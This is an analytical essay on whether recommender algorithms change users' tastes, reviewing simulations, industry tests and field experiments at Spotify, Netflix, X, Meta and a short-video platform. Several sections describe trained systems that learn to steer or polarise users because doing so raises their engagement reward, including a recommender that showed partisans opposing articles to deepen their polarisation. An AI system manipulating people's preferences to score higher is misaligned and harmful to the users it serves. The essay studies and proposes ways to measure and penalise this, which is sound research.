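The result comes from comparing a noisy recommender with a precise one that has a short horizon or the wrong model of taste. A recommender with the correct curve, optimized for the listener's enjoyment over several years, could choose an even split between A and B. Salvador points out that a platform can introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, models that track how familiar each person has become with a style, and more exploration than looks worthwhile in a single test.

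Knight's conclusions also depend on different parts of the curve. If familiarity never made anything stale, overplaying A would do no harm, but the recommender could still abandon C too early. If unfamiliar styles never became more enjoyable with familiarity, C would pass its test at once, but overplaying A would still make it stale. And if a stale item never recovered, resting A would be pointless. Laboratory studies of repeated exposure support the general rise and fall in liking, but mostly over a single session, whereas Knight's argument concerns years.

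Lokwani Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, argue that existing models, including rational addiction, can't explain how exposure, social influence, institutions and algorithms interact to shape listeners' preferences. They also treat taste as changing with each encounter, but they want to explain why some countries keep a varied musical culture while others converge on formulaic work. A model with one listener and one recommender can't explain this difference, because a listener's friends and local radio stations also affect what becomes familiar to her.

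Knight's model predicts that recommenders built for short-term engagement will offer a narrower selection than human curators do, and that their users will tire of it sooner. Researchers could test this. Salvador reports that the article proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with curators' playlists and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. Researchers would need to assign the playlists at random, since people who seek out a curator may already be more adventurous. They would also need to continue for much longer than the usual platform test. Otherwise they would stop, like the recommender testing C, before listeners had time to start liking the unfamiliar music.

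## When does maximising engagement reward changing the user?

A recommender can change people's tastes as a side effect, even when nothing in its calculations counts the change as a gain. Lankireddy and colleagues analysed one such recommender, which treats tastes as fixed although its suggestions pull users' tastes towards whatever it shows. Under certain conditions it still learns what people like, but it can polarise their tastes if it mostly repeats suggestions that have worked and rarely tries others.

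A recommender can also score higher because it changes tastes. Suppose engineers train one to raise total watch time over a year. If people with a strong taste for some kind of video watch more, the recommender can score higher by giving users that taste, so training can favour sequences of videos that create it. Both cases involve a preference shift, meaning a change in a user's tastes that would not have occurred, or not in that form, under a different system. Preventing the shift may reduce engagement only a little in the first case, but in the second it means giving up some of the watch time the system was trained to produce.

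### A calm item and a provocative one

Suppose a service shows a user one of two items each evening. She watches the calm item with probability 0.6 every time. She watches the provocative item with probability 0.4 at first, but each showing strengthens her taste for it and raises the probability by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Evening | Calm item | Calm total so far | Provocative item | Provocative total so far |
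|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

A myopic recommender maximises only the response to the next item. It compares 0.6 with 0.4 every evening, so it always shows the calm item. A long-horizon recommender maximises total engagement over many interactions. Over three evenings the two items tie at 1.8. Over four, the provocative item totals 2.8 and the calm item 2.4, and over thirty the totals are 28.8 and 18.

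Engineers often set the horizon with a discount factor, the weight each step gets relative to the one before. If the evenings continue indefinitely, the provocative item wins when this factor is above about 0.54. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, mention an earlier news recommender with a factor of 0.4 and a shopping recommender with a factor of 0.9. In the example, the calm item wins by 1.0 to 0.87 at a factor of 0.4, and the provocative item wins by 8.9 to 6.0 at 0.9.

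The user's taste can change even when the recommender has a short horizon. If the myopic recommender shows her the provocative item twice while exploring at random, she will watch it with probability 0.8 the next time. The myopic recommender then chooses it too, although it gained nothing from changing her taste.

We could also call the provocative item opera and the calm one pop. She doesn't enjoy opera much on the first evening, but she likes it more each time, and by the fourth evening she never misses it. Many people would be glad to acquire a taste this way, but much less glad to find that they couldn't stop watching angry arguments. The engagement figures are the same in both cases, so a recommender that uses only engagement data can't distinguish cultivation from manipulation. Knight recommends a longer horizon to give unfamiliar music time to catch on, but a longer horizon also rewards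 steering people towards anything that will hold their attention later.

### Incentives that a system doesn't act on

A system may have an incentive to do something and never learn to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach the system that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the example, showing the provocative item would raise anyone's four-evening total, but the incentive to show it is hidden from the myopic recommender.

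Krueger and colleagues found that engineers can reveal such an incentive without meaning to. They built a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 points a round, while always defecting averages −0.5. A myopic learner, which considers only the current round, should still defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

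The researchers then trained many myopic learners side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large groups, this often produced learners that cooperated, though each one still learned only from its current reward. This could happen even when they replaced learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the learners are compared.

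Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users return more often if they like the top article. Recommenders that went through this selection became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Once accuracy passed 60%, they also changed interests more than equally accurate recommenders that had not gone through selection. The simulation assumed that seeing articles changes users' interests, so the result shows that selection can amplify such changes, but it isn't evidence of how easily real people's interests change.

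The simulated site's audience also changed, and after a few hundred steps one type of user usually made up nearly all of it. A recommender can therefore become more accurate because less predictable users have left, even if nobody's taste has changed.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define steering more strictly in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They compare a recommender with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence on the user. The long-horizon recommender in the example does this. If tastes were fixed, the provocative item would stay at 0.4, so a recommender trained in that world would show the calm one.

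Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a system would learn such behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the highest total reward. The program made 30 recommendations to one of five simulated users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies of polarisation on social media.

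With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring which side they were on. For about another quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave the centrist mainly what he already liked. It treated new simulated users the same way.

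The second stage gives up some clicks to gain more later. Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If this moved her to the 75% limit, the last fifteen articles would bring in 5.25 more clicks than before.

A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source, got a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy even though a safer one did about as well. It is hard to judge from this comparison how much reward the steering added, because about a third of the simpler recommender's random choices also came from the opposing side and must have polarised partisans a little.

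The result shows that a standard method can learn to steer users when steering works, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built their simulation so that it would work. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. A voter who clicks on more left-wing articles may enjoy them more or may have come to believe them, and the simulation does not distinguish between the two.

### Estimating a shift before release

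Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change tastes before they release it. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect records of the menus that earlier recommenders offered and what users chose from them.
2. Train a model to estimate a user's present tastes from her history, and judge it by how well those tastes predict her next choice.
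3. Let the new recommender offer a menu to this simulated user, let the model choose for her, add the result to her history and repeat.

The second step requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether someone chose differently because her tastes had changed or because she was choosing less carefully.

Nobody can observe real users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. They adapted Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, in which people weigh their present tastes against tastes that promise more satisfaction. In their version, people drift towards tastes that the recommender seems likely to satisfy. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, and most users began near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near two other points on the circle, which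 let a recommender get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and they note that real settings may not have this property.

To decide which shifts to discourage, they picked two benchmarks they were willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, rather than trying to define a bad shift. The first is the tastes the user began with. The second is the tastes she would have developed with a random recommender, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. They scored the items she chose by how much those items would have been worth to someone with each set of benchmark tastes. They trained the penalised recommenders to raise these two scores as well as engagement.

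| Recommender | Engagement | Value of her choices by her starting tastes | Value by her tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one and drove most users' tastes to one part of the circle. Users ended up choosing items that had no value to them by their starting tastes. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept the long-horizon recommender much closer to the benchmarks but reduced its engagement by 30%, to less than the unpenalised myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would consider a 30% drop in engagement small.

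These figures come from training and evaluating the recommenders with the simulated people's true rules of behaviour. A company would have only an estimated model of that behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues used the estimated model, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but the unpenalised one's combined score was overestimated at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company relying on the estimate might choose the better recommender and still underestimate how much the other would have changed people's preferences.

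The penalty also treats opera and angry arguments alike. Over four evenings, opera scores 2.8 for engagement but only 1.6 by the listener's starting tastes, at 0.4 an evening. Pop scores 2.4 on both measures. The two scores add up to 4.8 for pop and 4.4 for opera, so a recommender with this penalty would not introduce her to opera. From the seventh evening, the penalty no longer protects her, because the total favours the item whose appeal grows, whether that is opera or arguments, unless engineers give her starting tastes more weight.

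Carroll and colleagues accept that their benchmarks will penalise some harmless shifts, and they don't want a system to try to keep tastes fixed. The random recommender isn't neutral either, since under mere exposure it pulls everyone's tastes towards the average of the catalogue. Whether that average is a better standard than the tastes a user ends up with is an ethical question that can't be settled with the user model.

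### Could a real recommender find such a strategy?

In a simulation, a program can practise on the same few users until it finds the best strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy eventually. The more complex forms that large services use have no such guarantee.

A recommender with real users has to detect small effects in very noisy data. Maystre and colleagues, who built a podcast recommender at Spotify, compare the task to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. They report that the effects of even large, lasting changes to recommendations are often hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in users' behaviour. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will happen to see the provocative item three times, which gives the system many accidental experiments. But it still has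 to connect the third showing with something that happens weeks later, after thousands of other recommendations.

Companies also limit exploration, because bad suggestions annoy users. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a recommender for a video platform in a simulator built from the platform's existing model of users' immediate responses. The rewards came from the same model, which kept the new recommender's suggestions close to the old one's. In a test with real users, the new recommender increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%.

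The simulator can represent momentum within a session, because its predictions depend on the latest videos and the user's responses to them. But each simulated session ends when the user leaves, and the description of her general interests stays fixed until then. A recommender trained in it therefore can't learn that making a user fond of arguments today will increase her engagement next month.

Some data may contain too little information about long-run effects to learn from. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) tested reinforcement-learning recommenders on review datasets often used to compare recommenders, and found that they earned less total reward as researchers gave future rewards more weight. If earlier recommendations had strongly affected later ratings, looking ahead should have helped. This is weak evidence about feeds, since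 people who review products don't respond to a new item every few seconds.

### How far ahead do deployed recommenders look?

According to Maystre and colleagues, companies almost always train recommenders on short-term measures, because long-term results are hard to measure and to attribute to any one recommendation. Their own system at Spotify instead estimates how likely a listener is to try a podcast, how trying it would change her relationship with the show, and how much more she would then listen to it over the next 60 days. In one test, the system increased the listening time that came from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the users it affected.

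Maystre and colleagues say that the system works by encouraging listening habits with particular shows, so it comes close to a recommender rewarded for building a habit stock. But it could succeed without changing anyone's taste. People often don't stay with the podcasts they are most likely to try, and a recommender that looks 60 days ahead may just be better at finding shows that suit a listener's existing taste. The listening record is consistent with both explanations.

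The Chinese company Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to raise the long-run value of the relationship between each viewer and each creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test on 20% of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. An earlier test, aimed at raising revenue from a live-streaming feed, increased total revenue by 38.64%. Long-horizon training can therefore greatly affect how much people spend, but the tests didn't measure whether viewers' tastes had changed.

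*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Pinterest, a service for saving and sharing images. The team avoided reinforcement learning because it is difficult to run on a large service. Instead, they looked for behaviour within a session, such as saving images, that predicts whether people will come back, and trained existing models to encourage it. Such behaviour may predict return visits without causing them, because users who save a lot may have been keener to begin with.

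Pinterest rewards its recommender partly for broadening what people engage with. Its engineers gave double weight to examples in which a user had responded to an image unlike any of her established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%. This is closer to the opera case than to the arguments, and it shows that a company may profit from wider interests as well as stronger ones. But the engineers had also trained the recommender to favour unfamiliar images, so people may have engaged with more kinds of content because they saw more kinds.

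There is no known evidence from 2025 or 2026 that a deployed recommender learned to shift its users' tastes because doing so raised engagement. The company tests don't rule this out, because they measured behaviour inside the service, which would look much the same if the recommender had instead become better at predicting users' existing tastes.

### Can A/B tests select for habit?

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its service, leaves others with the old one and compares the results. A team might test dozens of versions in a year and keep the winners. Even if every version is myopic, longer-term effects can influence which ones the company keeps.

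Suppose two teams each build a myopic recommender for the calm and provocative items. To give new content a chance, the second team shows everyone the provocative item on the first two evenings before normal ranking begins. After two evenings, the first version leads by 1.2 to 1.0. By then, users of the second version will watch the provocative item with probability 0.8, so normal ranking keeps showing it. After four evenings, the second version leads by 2.8 to 2.4. A company that compares the versions over four evenings will adopt the second, though nobody designed it to change tastes.

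This resembles the selection of myopic learners that Krueger and colleagues studied in simulations, though selection there was automatic and did not involve product tests. For product tests to have the same effect, users must stay with one version long enough for the habits it builds to improve its own results. If the company moved people between versions every evening, much of the improvement would appear in the other version's results. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar remedy, rotating learners among copies of the environment. It worked in their simple games but not in the simulated news site.

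Companies do keep users in one test group long enough to detect some habits. *SWIM* (2026) describes a seven-day test of a system that picks the best of about 70 possible orderings of videos for Kuaishou's main feed. The system raised time in the app by 0.351% and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.048%. Pinterest's tests lasted three to four weeks, and one in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) lasted about two months. The version in the two-month test was trained to predict whether people would return to images they had saved, and it increased clicks on such images within a week by 1.18%. Companies evidently care about gains far smaller than the 30% loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues' penalty caused.

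A longer test that selects for return visits can keep versions that build habits, but it can also remove versions that annoy users, because people may return less often to a service they dislike. Wang and colleagues tried to discourage images that people open and abandon within a second. The first version improved the overall figures for the home feed, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and returning less often, so the team changed it.

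Even when a change in engagement lasts, the user's taste may have stayed the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which engagement stayed higher after a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good had ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and rearranged their feeds accordingly, which persuasion or novelty alone would not explain. A company that looked only at total engagement could easily have concluded that its users had formed a new habit.

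## What do experiments on recommenders show?

Laboratory experiments can come closer to measuring taste than companies' own tests do, because researchers can show everyone the same item and ask how much they liked it. Field experiments use real recommenders and far more people, but they mostly record what people play, follow or believe.

### Predictions that move ratings

Many services predict how many stars a user would give an item, show her the prediction and later ask for her own rating. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports an early test of whether the prediction affects her rating. Users rated films they had rated before. They mostly repeated their old rating when they saw no prediction, but tended to move towards a prediction that the researchers had set a point above or below it. Users moved towards both accurate and inaccurate predictions, although they could detect that a system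 was manipulating them.

These users had seen the films before the experiment, so the number may have changed how they remembered a film rather than how much they enjoyed it. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore used material that was new to people. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Six groups saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars before they rated it, and a seventh saw none. The second experiment used a working recommender whose predictions the researchers shifted up or down. The third used jokes and shifts of several sizes. Ratings moved towards the displayed number, and did so across the range of shifts.

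Psychologists call this anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. People's estimates shifted towards the number the wheel landed on, although they knew it was random.

Everyone in the comedy experiment watched the same episode, so neither the account nor the recommender's choice of items can explain the result. The remaining explanations are a change in taste, a change in knowledge, and a measurement problem, since the prediction may change how many stars a viewer gives the episode without changing how much she enjoys it. Adomavicius and colleagues told some groups that the recommender was still in its early stages, and they report that trust in the system had an effect separate from that of the predicted rating. This suggests that people partly treated the prediction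 as information about the show.

Later work by the same group suggests that some of the shift is only in how people report their preferences. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical predictions distorted ratings less than numerical ones, though no display removed the distortion. One reason is that people can easily reuse a number when asked to rate on the same scale. A viewer's enjoyment of a comedy she has already watched shouldn't depend on whether the prediction was a number or a picture. The earlier experiments, published in a journal as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, show that predictions can manipulate ratings, but it is less clear how much they change preferences.

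To test whether seeing a high predicted rating changes people's taste for a comedy, researchers could wait a few weeks after participants rate the first episode, then offer them a choice between another episode and an unfamiliar show, with no ratings displayed. They would also need to check whether participants who had seen the high prediction enjoyed the new episode more, since someone may choose it because they remember giving the first one four stars.

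Even if seeing predictions changes only people's ratings and not their tastes, the changed ratings can mislead a recommender that learns from them. Suppose a listener would give a record 3 stars, but she sees a prediction of 4 and gives it 3.4. The prediction error falls from 1 star to 0.6, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is. It also overestimates how much she likes the record when it learns from her rating. Adomavicius and colleagues warn of both problems.

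### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In spring 2019, Spotify tested two ways of introducing podcasts to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played one on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions near the top of the home page. For about half, a model chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographics. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

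*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) reports that personalisation raised podcast streams per user by 28.9% over two weeks. All the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have tried one anyway streamed slightly fewer.

The researchers measured how widely each person listened across the 13 categories that creators use to label their podcasts. Their measure, Shannon entropy, is zero for someone who listens to only one category and rises as they spread their listening more evenly. An even split between two categories scores 0.69, and a nine-to-one split scores 0.33. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower with personalisation, while a measure of how much listeners differed from one another was 6% higher.

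These two changes can occur together. Suppose everyone used to hear half comedy and half news, and now half the listeners hear only comedy and the rest hear only news. Each person now hears a narrower range, and listeners differ more from one another.

People can listen to a narrower range of podcasts without their tastes narrowing. The model selected the podcasts each person was most likely to follow, and these will often resemble one another more than popular shows do. Personalisation also brought in people who would otherwise have heard no podcasts. Average entropy across everyone, with non-listeners scored as zero, was 21% higher with personalisation.

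The suggestions appeared only on the home page, but personalisation also raised streams that began elsewhere in the app, such as in search or the user's library, by 10.5%. The range of this other listening was 3.3% narrower. Holtz and colleagues think this may be a sign that recommendations affect preferences. But the row of suggestions disappeared once a person had streamed or followed a podcast. A listener who liked her first show might then have looked for the next episode in her library or through search because she knew about the show or had saved it, without any change in her taste.

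Holtz and colleagues followed users for eleven weeks after the test. The differences in how much and how widely people listened shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This best fits the recommender explanation, since people seem to have played what the home page showed and stopped when it showed something else. But the differences could also have shrunk because the comparison group caught up, and the number of podcasts on Spotify's home page varied considerably in those months.

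The experiment also gave people little chance to develop a taste, since those whom personalisation drew in streamed only about 1.5 podcasts each during the two weeks. A better test would personalise suggestions for months, then offer both groups the same unfamiliar podcasts, with equal numbers from each category.

### A better recommender at Netflix

In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Netflix at the time, studied a holdback test on 8.5 million of its subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it.

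The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, and viewing moved in the same direction. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of every title's share, which gives 1 if a single title gets every play and 0.1 if ten titles share the plays equally. This measure fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

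Total viewing time rose by 0.37%, or about two minutes a week for someone who watches ten hours. People played 1.2% more distinct titles and completed more of them, but a slightly smaller share of their plays lasted 30 minutes or got a thumbs-up. They may have liked the extra titles a little less than their usual choices.

Aridor and colleagues explain these results with a model in which tastes stay fixed. A recommendation raises a title's value to the viewer by saving her the trouble of searching. Suppose it adds 0.3, and doing something else is worth 0. Subtracting the trouble of searching, a popular film is worth −0.4 to her and a less popular one −0.1. If Netflix recommends the popular film, its value rises only to −0.1, so she watches nothing. Recommending the less popular film instead raises its value to 0.2, so she watches it. The recommender has increased her viewing by finding a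 film that already suited her.

The gains held steady or grew during the 60 days. They could have grown because viewers formed a habit or because engineers released further improvements during the test. The results therefore support the recommender explanation, though viewers may also have learned about new titles. To test whether tastes changed, Netflix could afterwards give both groups the same recommender and see what they choose from an unranked list of unfamiliar titles.

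The Netflix and Spotify results both suggest that better personalisation spreads an audience over a wider range of material. They are weaker evidence on whether it narrows an individual's range, because Spotify counted categories and Netflix counted titles, and a subscriber could play more titles from fewer genres. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left each person's range unchanged or wider but made the audience's consumption as a whole more concentrated. The effect probably depends on the algorithm and the service.

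### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In their experiment on X's two feeds, Gauthier and colleagues measured people's political opinions and which accounts they followed. They recruited users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the experiment. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and the other 24% had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Around 85% said they had done so always or most of the time.

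The table shows the effect of switching feeds, compared with staying on the original feed. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
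| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically clear effect on everything except partisanship and hostility. Switching it off had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small for one person and would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The changes were easier to see on individual questions. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

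The opinions in the table are not tastes in the sense used here, because a person's view of the war depends on what she believes about it. The two feeds gave people different information. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts by political activists appeared 27% more often. The changes in opinion therefore fit the knowledge explanation better than the taste explanation, provided that "knowledge" includes mistaken beliefs.

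Following a conservative account may seem closer to a taste, but people may also have discovered accounts that suited views they already held. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

More direct evidence that people's accounts changed comes from participants who let the researchers record what appeared in their feeds. Among those who had started with the chronological feed, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed led to 60% more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological version of their feed. As we saw earlier, they had followed more of these accounts.

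The follow list could also explain why switching the algorithm on had more effect than switching it off. An ordinary habit stock would not produce this difference. Suppose that each week the algorithm adds one extra unit to the stock and 10% of the stock fades. A new user gains 5.2 units in seven weeks. A long-standing user with a stock of 10 who switches the algorithm off loses the same amount over seven weeks. But an account she follows stays on her list until she removes it, even after she switches the algorithm off.

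Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has lasting effects through the accounts people follow. But they did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and their evidence for persistence comes partly from comparing users who had chosen the chronological feed with users who had not. Those who had chosen it were older and more educated, and they used X more often. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics gave similar results, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure. People who had avoided the algorithm because they wanted more control might also respond to it differently.

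In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that nobody knows whether the experiment's effect would grow or fade over a longer period. Researchers could find out by switching the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed for seven weeks, then off for another seven, and restoring the original follows for a random half of them. If opinions moved back only in that half, the changed follow lists would explain why the shift lasted in the other half. To test whether tastes had changed, researchers could then ask all the users to choose from an unranked mix of posts by unfamiliar accounts.

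### Why did the Meta experiments find no political effect?

In 2023, academics working with Meta published experiments they had run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In the main experiment, as Gauthier and colleagues describe it, the researchers replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. This substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Related studies of like-minded content and reshared political news on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

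Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on opinions in either the Meta experiment or the X experiment. But the X researchers also switched the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it, and the Meta researchers did not. The Meta result could therefore mean either that the algorithm has no political effect or that its effect had already happened and didn't wear off during the experiment.

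The two companies' algorithms may also have different effects. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted in the Science Media Centre Spain article, considers the X and Meta findings complementary and attributes the difference between them to the platforms' dynamics and business models. X in 2023 differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, audience and supply of political posts.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that experiments in which people leave a platform may support their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends there and have more time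 for other things, so these experiments can't isolate the role of followed accounts.

Partisanship and hostility between parties did not change in either half of the X experiment or in the Meta study. Partisanship may be too rigid to change in a few weeks, but hostility can change. When independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in X's algorithmic feed, people's feelings towards the other party changed. An algorithm's effect on hostility therefore depends on what it promotes, and comparing two existing feeds may miss effects that a different ranking would have.

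Of the Meta results, the fall in use bears most clearly on the four explanations, because it shows that the recommender affected how much time people spent on Meta's platforms. The lack of change in attitudes is little evidence about taste, because the researchers did not test what people would choose from a neutral menu. They would have needed to run that test before the algorithm first shaped people's feeds and again after people had used it for some time.

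### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang examine a campaign against late-night viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

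During the eight-day campaign, 18% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. The campaign increased use of the app instead of reducing it as intended. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use was 2.18% higher. If the campaign affected only those who received a reminder because of it, their late-night use nearly doubled, a large response to one clip of less than thirty seconds.

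After the campaign ended, late-night use remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks, and total use remained about 1% higher for six weeks.

Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. It had little information about whether they liked such videos because it rarely showed them any. Their responses to the reminders supplied that information, and the recommender then changed what it showed them. In Knight's model, a recommender can likewise keep underestimating an item because it has stopped testing that item.

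Changes in people's feeds support this explanation. After the campaign, the recommender showed the campaign group relatively more videos about games, anime and sports, and relatively fewer about books, cars and farming. Games, anime and sports often appear in the feeds of people who like celebrity content.

The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrities. If the reminders had given people a taste for celebrities, this share should have risen most for celebrity videos and similar categories. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not rank, did not change.

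However, the mix of categories in the feed barely changed. In the weeks after the campaign, games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommendations, and celebrity entertainment from 2.03% to 2.04%. The explanation therefore relies heavily on the recommender choosing better videos within each category. Luo, Yao and Zhang infer this from the rising share of recommended videos that people watched, but that share would also rise if people had become more willing to watch whatever came next.

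The time of day could also affect the feed, because the recommender uses it to rank videos. If the recommender normally shows more games and anime at night, people who stay up later will get more of them even if it has learned nothing new about their interests.

Habit may also be part of the explanation. In the weeks after the sleep campaign, between a quarter and a half of the original effect on late-night use remained, roughly the same share as in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues. People who had got used to watching at 2 a.m. might well have continued. Luo, Yao and Zhang reply that a habit would make people repeat their existing viewing patterns and would not rearrange recommendations across 38 categories. That is a good argument against habit as the whole explanation, but habit could still have contributed.

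The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups could be due to chance.

The study gives considerable support to the recommender explanation and little to a lasting change of taste. The company could test this directly by excluding the campaign week's responses from the recommender's training data for a random half of the campaign group. If the extra viewing continued only in the half whose responses were kept, the recommender's learning would explain why it lasted. If it continued in both halves, the viewers themselves would probably have changed, and showing them a neutral menu could test whether their taste in videos was part of that change.

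The study did not measure sleep or well-being. A recommender might find videos that better suit people's existing tastes and still leave them worse off the next morning.

### How could an experiment isolate taste?

A more decisive experiment could randomly assign listeners to several months of recommendations with either extra jazz or extra folk. Both groups would receive the same total amount of music and the same amount of unfamiliar material, so that a general interest in music or in the service wouldn't be mistaken for a taste for jazz.

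The researchers would then stop the special recommendations, wait several weeks and give everyone the neutral-menu test with unfamiliar records. Listeners would hear the records they chose in full, so the researchers could compare enjoyment as well as choices.

Two additions to the experiment would help separate changes in taste from changes in knowledge. Listeners could rate some familiar jazz and folk records before and after the experiment, without seeing any predictions. A third group could receive descriptions and short samples of jazz without months of listening. If only months of listening raised ratings of familiar jazz, a change in taste would be the better explanation.

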